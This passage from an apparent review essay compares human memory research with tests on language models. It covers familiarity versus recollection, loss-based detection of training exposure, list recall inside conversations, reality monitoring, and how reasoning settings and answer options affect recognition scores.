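In 1972 Tulving distinguished *episodic memory*, which is memory for particular events in one's own past, from *semantic memory*, which is general knowledge. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) illustrates the first with a conversation someone had with their bank last Tuesday and the second with the fact that banks offer overdraft protection.

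The students in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment knew the word *cannon* before they heard it on the tape. Those who left it out of the recall booklet still knew the word and had only failed to remember that it was on the list. Mandler (1980) points out in *Recognizing* that researchers running recognition experiments have usually asked people whether they have met an item before, and have rarely asked them to identify it.

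A question about who wrote a book tests semantic memory. The closest tests in people are Hart's general-knowledge questions and Brown and McNeill's definitions of rare words. Experiments in which people study a list of words are a weaker guide. For example, the slope of about 0.8 in human recognition memory describes how much studied and unstudied words vary in strength, so it gives no reason to expect the same slope when a model judges facts.

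Tulving and Pearlstone also knew which words their students had heard. Researchers who test models on real facts usually can't check what the training text contained, so they have to infer that a fact is available from the same kinds of test they use to measure access.

### The butcher on the bus

Mandler describes someone who sees a man on a bus and is sure they have met him, but does not know where. The person then searches through possible contexts, such as work, television or the milk round, and may realise that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Psychologists call the first feeling *familiarity* and the retrieval of details about the earlier meeting *recollection*.

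Familiarity in this sense is still about a past encounter. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, distinguish knowing that an animal is a dog from sensing that you have met that dog before.

Mandler and Yonelinas both argue that familiarity and recollection are separate processes. In a 1969 experiment by Mandler and colleagues, people sorted words into categories of their own choosing, and those who used more categories later recalled more words. The number of categories was only weakly related to immediate recognition, but much more strongly related to recognition five weeks later. Mandler explains this by proposing that familiarity fades faster than the links between words, so people come to rely more on retrieval. Yonelinas and colleagues add that time pressure disrupts judgements about which items went together more than judgements about single items, and that over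 short delays, memory for single items fades faster than memory for which items went together.

John Wixted and others reply that a single scale of memory strength can explain people's decisions. In *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (2004), Wixted and Stretch accept that recollection and familiarity both exist but propose that people combine them into one quantity before deciding. On this view, someone who says "I remember it" instead of "I just know it" is applying a stricter threshold to the same scale. *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007) reports that nearly all studies comparing signal detection with the main two-process model favoured signal detection.

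Evidence from brain damage is also in dispute. If the hippocampus served only recollection, patients with damage there should be much worse at free recall than at recognition. *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory* (Wixted and Squire, 2010) describes a group of patients with almost the same average standardised scores for recall (−1.83) and recognition (−1.91). A larger study of 56 patients had seemed to show a greater deficit in recall, but the difference disappeared without one unusual person among the 55 healthy controls.

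This dispute limits what a recognition score can reveal about any memory. Yonelinas and colleagues point out that two people can get the same forced-choice score for entirely different reasons. Likewise, a model's score can show that the model has some information about the right answer, but not what kind.

### Does a model have a counterpart to either?

Orhan used a model's loss on a sentence as the counterpart to familiarity, which seems natural. But a low loss only means that the model gives the sentence a high probability, which may be because the sentence is well written or resembles others, even if the model was not trained on it.

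Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, separated these causes with two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose training texts are public, so anyone can count how often a sentence appears in each collection. Nik Khah took 747 sentences from the middle of six novels and gave each one to a model from each family. If exposure leaves a trace, the model whose training text contains a sentence more often should assign it a relatively lower loss. Among sentences from the same book, the correlation had the expected sign but was only −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters, which explains less than 1% of the variation. For a larger pair of models, it was −0.07 and not statistically significant.

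Nik Khah also replaced one word in some sentences with a near-synonym. The small OLMo-2 model preferred the original in over 90% of pairs, but its preference was about as strong for sentences that had appeared once in its training text as for those that had appeared a hundred times. The preference apparently came from the author's choice of words. It could also raise scores on Orhan's hardest pairs, which consist of a studied sentence and a copy with one word changed, so the right baseline for those pairs is the same model before it studied the sentences.

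Loss worked better on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, distinguishing originals from edited versions with an AUC of 0.83. But famous lines are common in both collections, so Nik Khah could not separate the effect of exposure from the effect of fame. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular sentence, unless the researcher controlled the training.

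Familiar names are a closer match to the butcher on the bus. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the hidden states of the Bielik models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. As the models got larger, the number of familiar athletes they were reliable about rose from 0 to 19 out of 42, but none of the familiarity measures tracked this rise. A name can therefore be familiar to a model that still gets facts about the athlete wrong. However, this is semantic familiarity, since it doesn't involve a specific earlier encounter with the name.

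There is also some evidence that models store when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with made-up names replacing the real ones. A probe of the model's hidden states could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on. After further training on the task, the model could report with about 80% accuracy the stage at which a name had appeared.

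A model's information about when it trained on something contains much less than a recollection does. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an earlier dataset, that dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. Extra passes through a dataset also moved it in that direction, so the scale partly reflects how much the model trained on something. The experiment gives no evidence that the model stored other details of the occasion, such as which facts came in the same batch. The model also needed extra training before it could report the stage at which it had seen the data, so an ordinary chatbot's claim to remember reading a book is poor evidence that it did.

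### A list of words inside a conversation

Researchers can get closer to an episodic test by presenting the items in a conversation, because they then know exactly what the model received and when. *Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) was an early attempt at this with one small model, Mistral-7B. GAPS refers to Tulving's General Abstract Processing System, a framework for describing an act of remembering.

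Chauvet adapted an experiment in which Tulving compared recognition and recall using the same cues. The model received a list of 48 common words and then 32 cue words. Eight cues were on the list, eight were associated with a listed word, eight rhymed with one and eight were unrelated. Chauvet asked the model whether each cue was on the list in the recognition test, and to name a listed word that the cue brought to mind in the recall test. Chauvet repeated the list in every prompt for the "immediate" version and gave it only at the start of the chat for the "delayed" version. The table shows how often people and the model answered that a cue was on the list.

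| Cue word | People, immediate | People, delayed | Mistral-7B, immediate | Mistral-7B, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 78% | 71% | 100% | 46% |
| Associated with a listed word | 15% | 20% | 0% | 47% |
| Rhyming with a listed word | 9% | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| Unrelated | 8% | 18% | 0% | 41% |

The recognition results do not support Chauvet's view that the model's performance is generally comparable to people's, with some extreme differences. In the immediate test, the list was in the prompt, so the model only had to look for the word. In the delayed test, it accepted 46% of the listed words and, on average, 46% of the others, so its d′ was zero. People's d′, calculated from the listed and unrelated words, was about 2.2 in the immediate test and 1.5 in the delayed one.

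Recall from associated words looks more human. People produced a listed word 54% of the time in the immediate test and 37% in the delayed one, and the model did so 49% and 40% of the time. But Chauvet got some of these cues by asking the model for a word strongly associated with each listed word, so the model could often name a listed word by giving its first association, without using the list. Its other answers suggest that it did this. In the delayed test, it usually answered with a sensible associate whether or not that word was on the list, and it never produced a listed word when the cue was itself on the list. When Chauvet asked for the first word, the second word and so on, one run produced only edible fruits, none of which were on the list.

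Chauvet concludes that knowledge from pretraining outweighed memory for the list. The list may instead have dropped out of the model's input before the delayed questions, in which case the model had no list to remember.

The word "delay" can be misleading when applied to models. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) notes that a model has almost lossless access to earlier parts of its input, whereas people's memory of an episode loses information. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* describes a delayed condition in which models solved maths problems between studying a list and being tested on it. Such a task gives a person's memory time to fade, but for a model it adds text, which may interfere with retrieving the list but does not erase it.

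Engineers use "episodic memory" in another sense. According to *PRIME* (2025), they usually implement it as a database of past conversations that a program searches when needed. Such a system can return one of these conversations word for word, but if it fails, the failure might come from the search program and reveal nothing about the model.

### Who said that word?

People sometimes confuse what they imagined with what they saw or heard, and psychologists call the ability to tell these apart *reality monitoring*. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tests this ability in six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. This is closer to a test of episodic memory than asking for a fact is, because the right answer depends on what happened in one conversation.

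For half of the word pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and generated the second. It then had to label the second word as given to it or generated by it, and report how confident it was.

When asked this question immediately after each pair, all six models identified every word they had made up. They did less well on words they had received, partly because they sometimes copied the word incorrectly. In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the words they had received but only 38% of the words they had made up.

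Most of this effect looks like a bias towards answering "external", although Ranjan and colleagues interpret it as an advantage for received words, in line with a theory that people remember more perceptual detail about things they have seen or heard. The models labelled 76% of the received words and 62% of their own as "external", and most had a d′ close to zero. Only Llama 3.3 70B clearly distinguished the two, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. People are also biased towards thinking their own words came from outside, but they score well above chance on similar tasks.

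When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, Llama's d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.3, but its confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUC 0.34). Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which is below chance and means that it had the information but gave the wrong answer.

A person who fails this test has probably forgotten where the word came from. A model's input normally includes the whole conversation, with each turn labeled, so a model that fails has not used information in its input, unless the conversation was too long to fit. Ranjan and colleagues left the input limit at the software's default, so some of the longer conversations may have been cut short, although Llama's good scores make this unlikely to be the main explanation for the errors. In either case, the errors don't show that models forget as people do.

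### Asking a thousand times

Testing a person's memory changes it. Mandler cites experiments in which words became more familiar each time people saw or recalled them, even if the words had appeared only in irrelevant instructions.

A model starts each new conversation with the same weights, so it learns nothing from questions asked in earlier ones. This makes some experiments cleaner than their human versions. Xia and colleagues could test a model on a word it had missed with no letter, a correct letter and a wrong letter, whereas a person who had already seen the correct letter could not be tested fairly in the other two conditions. The advantage disappears if the questions are asked in one conversation, because earlier answers then become part of the input.

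Repetition makes it harder to compare how often people and models fail. A person usually gets one attempt at a word, while the researcher decides how many a model gets. The more attempts the model gets, the fewer words count as failures. When Xia and colleagues made the sampling less varied, their two smallest models failed on more words, but the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures stayed about the same. That ratio also levelled off after ten samples. It is therefore more reliable than the failure rate, which should not be compared with a human rate from single attempts.

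### Effort is a setting

Calderon and colleagues compare a model's thinking to the deliberate effort that often resolves a tip-of-the-tongue state. The comparison is reasonable, but people control that effort themselves. Someone who can't recall a name can keep trying, think of related people or give up, whereas whoever runs a model decides whether it can reason before answering, and often for how long. The same fact can therefore be inaccessible to a model at one setting and accessible at another.

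Xia and colleagues retested their models on words that the models had failed to name 21 times. Telling the models to think step by step, without a hint, brought out 31 percentage points more of the English words than a second try with the same number of samples, and 6 points more of the Chinese words. A report that a model "cannot recall" a fact should therefore include the model's reasoning settings. So should a report on a test for deliberate failure. Clinicians assume that a low score on a very easy test may mean that the person isn't trying, but a model may do badly because someone switched its reasoning off.

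A model's judgement of whether it can answer also changes as it reasons. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to maths problems and asked it at various points whether it could solve the problem correctly. Its yes or no became more definite as it wrote more. The analysis measured how well the early judgements predicted the final one, so it shows that the model's judgement settled during reasoning, but not that the judgement was accurate.

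### A hint is also something to compute with

If a researcher chooses a word list at random, a person cannot work out from the word *cannon* itself whether it was on the list, so a high recognition score must come from memory. But the right answer to a factual question usually fits the question better than the distractors do, so a model may instead work it out from the options or, as in the dispute over retrieval and constrained search, from a hint.

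People also use the options in a multiple-choice question to work out the answer. But models have had far more practice, because their training text contains a great many such questions, often with answers. Test-taking skill may therefore account for some of their success on recognition tests.

Xia and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted more examples of words that models could neither name nor recognise. They added rarer words twice, but the models could still match the definitions to the right options. The distractors for these words were easier to rule out, so they concluded that they needed harder distractors rather than rarer words.

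This weakens the inference that a model had stored whatever it recognises, which is safe in a well-designed list experiment. It also makes the model's gap between recognition and recall hard to compare with people's. Xia and colleagues say the decisive missing control is to test people on the same words.

### Is a functional likeness enough?

Researchers who use these tests on models often say they are borrowing psychologists' methods without their theories. Xia and colleagues write that tip-of-the-tongue research supplies "our paradigm, not our theory". Fu and colleagues use the term "functional" feeling of knowing for a model's judgement of whether it can answer, and say their training method does not reproduce the process Koriat proposed for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts a model has encoded but can't recall may be a "functional analogue" of words on the tip of the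 tongue, but they don't claim that models have human-like cognitive processes. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems for language models, treats terms such as "episodic memory" as design vocabulary and warns against reading them as evidence that human memory and model memory are equivalent.

This defence works for conclusions about what a model does under stated conditions. If a model produces far more of the missing words when given a correct first letter than when given a second try, the difference is real whatever happens inside the model, and many of the original failures were not simple ignorance. These conclusions rest on controls such as wrong letters and repeated attempts, not on any resemblance to people.

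The defence does not justify applying human norms to models. The pass mark on the Test of Memory Malingering, for example, depends on how well people with brain injuries do on it. Researchers also cannot assume that a model's feeling of knowing is accurate just because Hart's subjects could predict what they would recognise.

A cued recall test can't establish how a model arrives at an answer. Xia and colleagues count a word as available if a cue can bring it out, whether the model retrieves it directly or searches for it. The definition is legitimate, but under it, a word's availability isn't evidence of human-like retrieval.

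Calderon and colleagues suggest that systems that store information under one set of conditions and recall it under another may generally fail to recall some of what they store. This is plausible, but similar failures can have different causes. A person may fail to recognise a studied word because a new context has changed its meaning, while the reversal curse comes from the order in which a model learned to predict words. Training on text in both orders could help the model, but the person needs a cue that restores the meaning she studied.

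A measured similarity between a model's memory and a person's may not last, because companies keep training their models. Fu and colleagues taught new facts to seven models and checked whether each could still tell which questions it would answer correctly. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six got worse at predicting which ones they would get right. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUC of its predictions fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. Further training on these predictions raised the AUC to 0.79 and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy. A result about a model's feeling of knowing therefore applies to one version of the model, and researchers have to test it again after each update.
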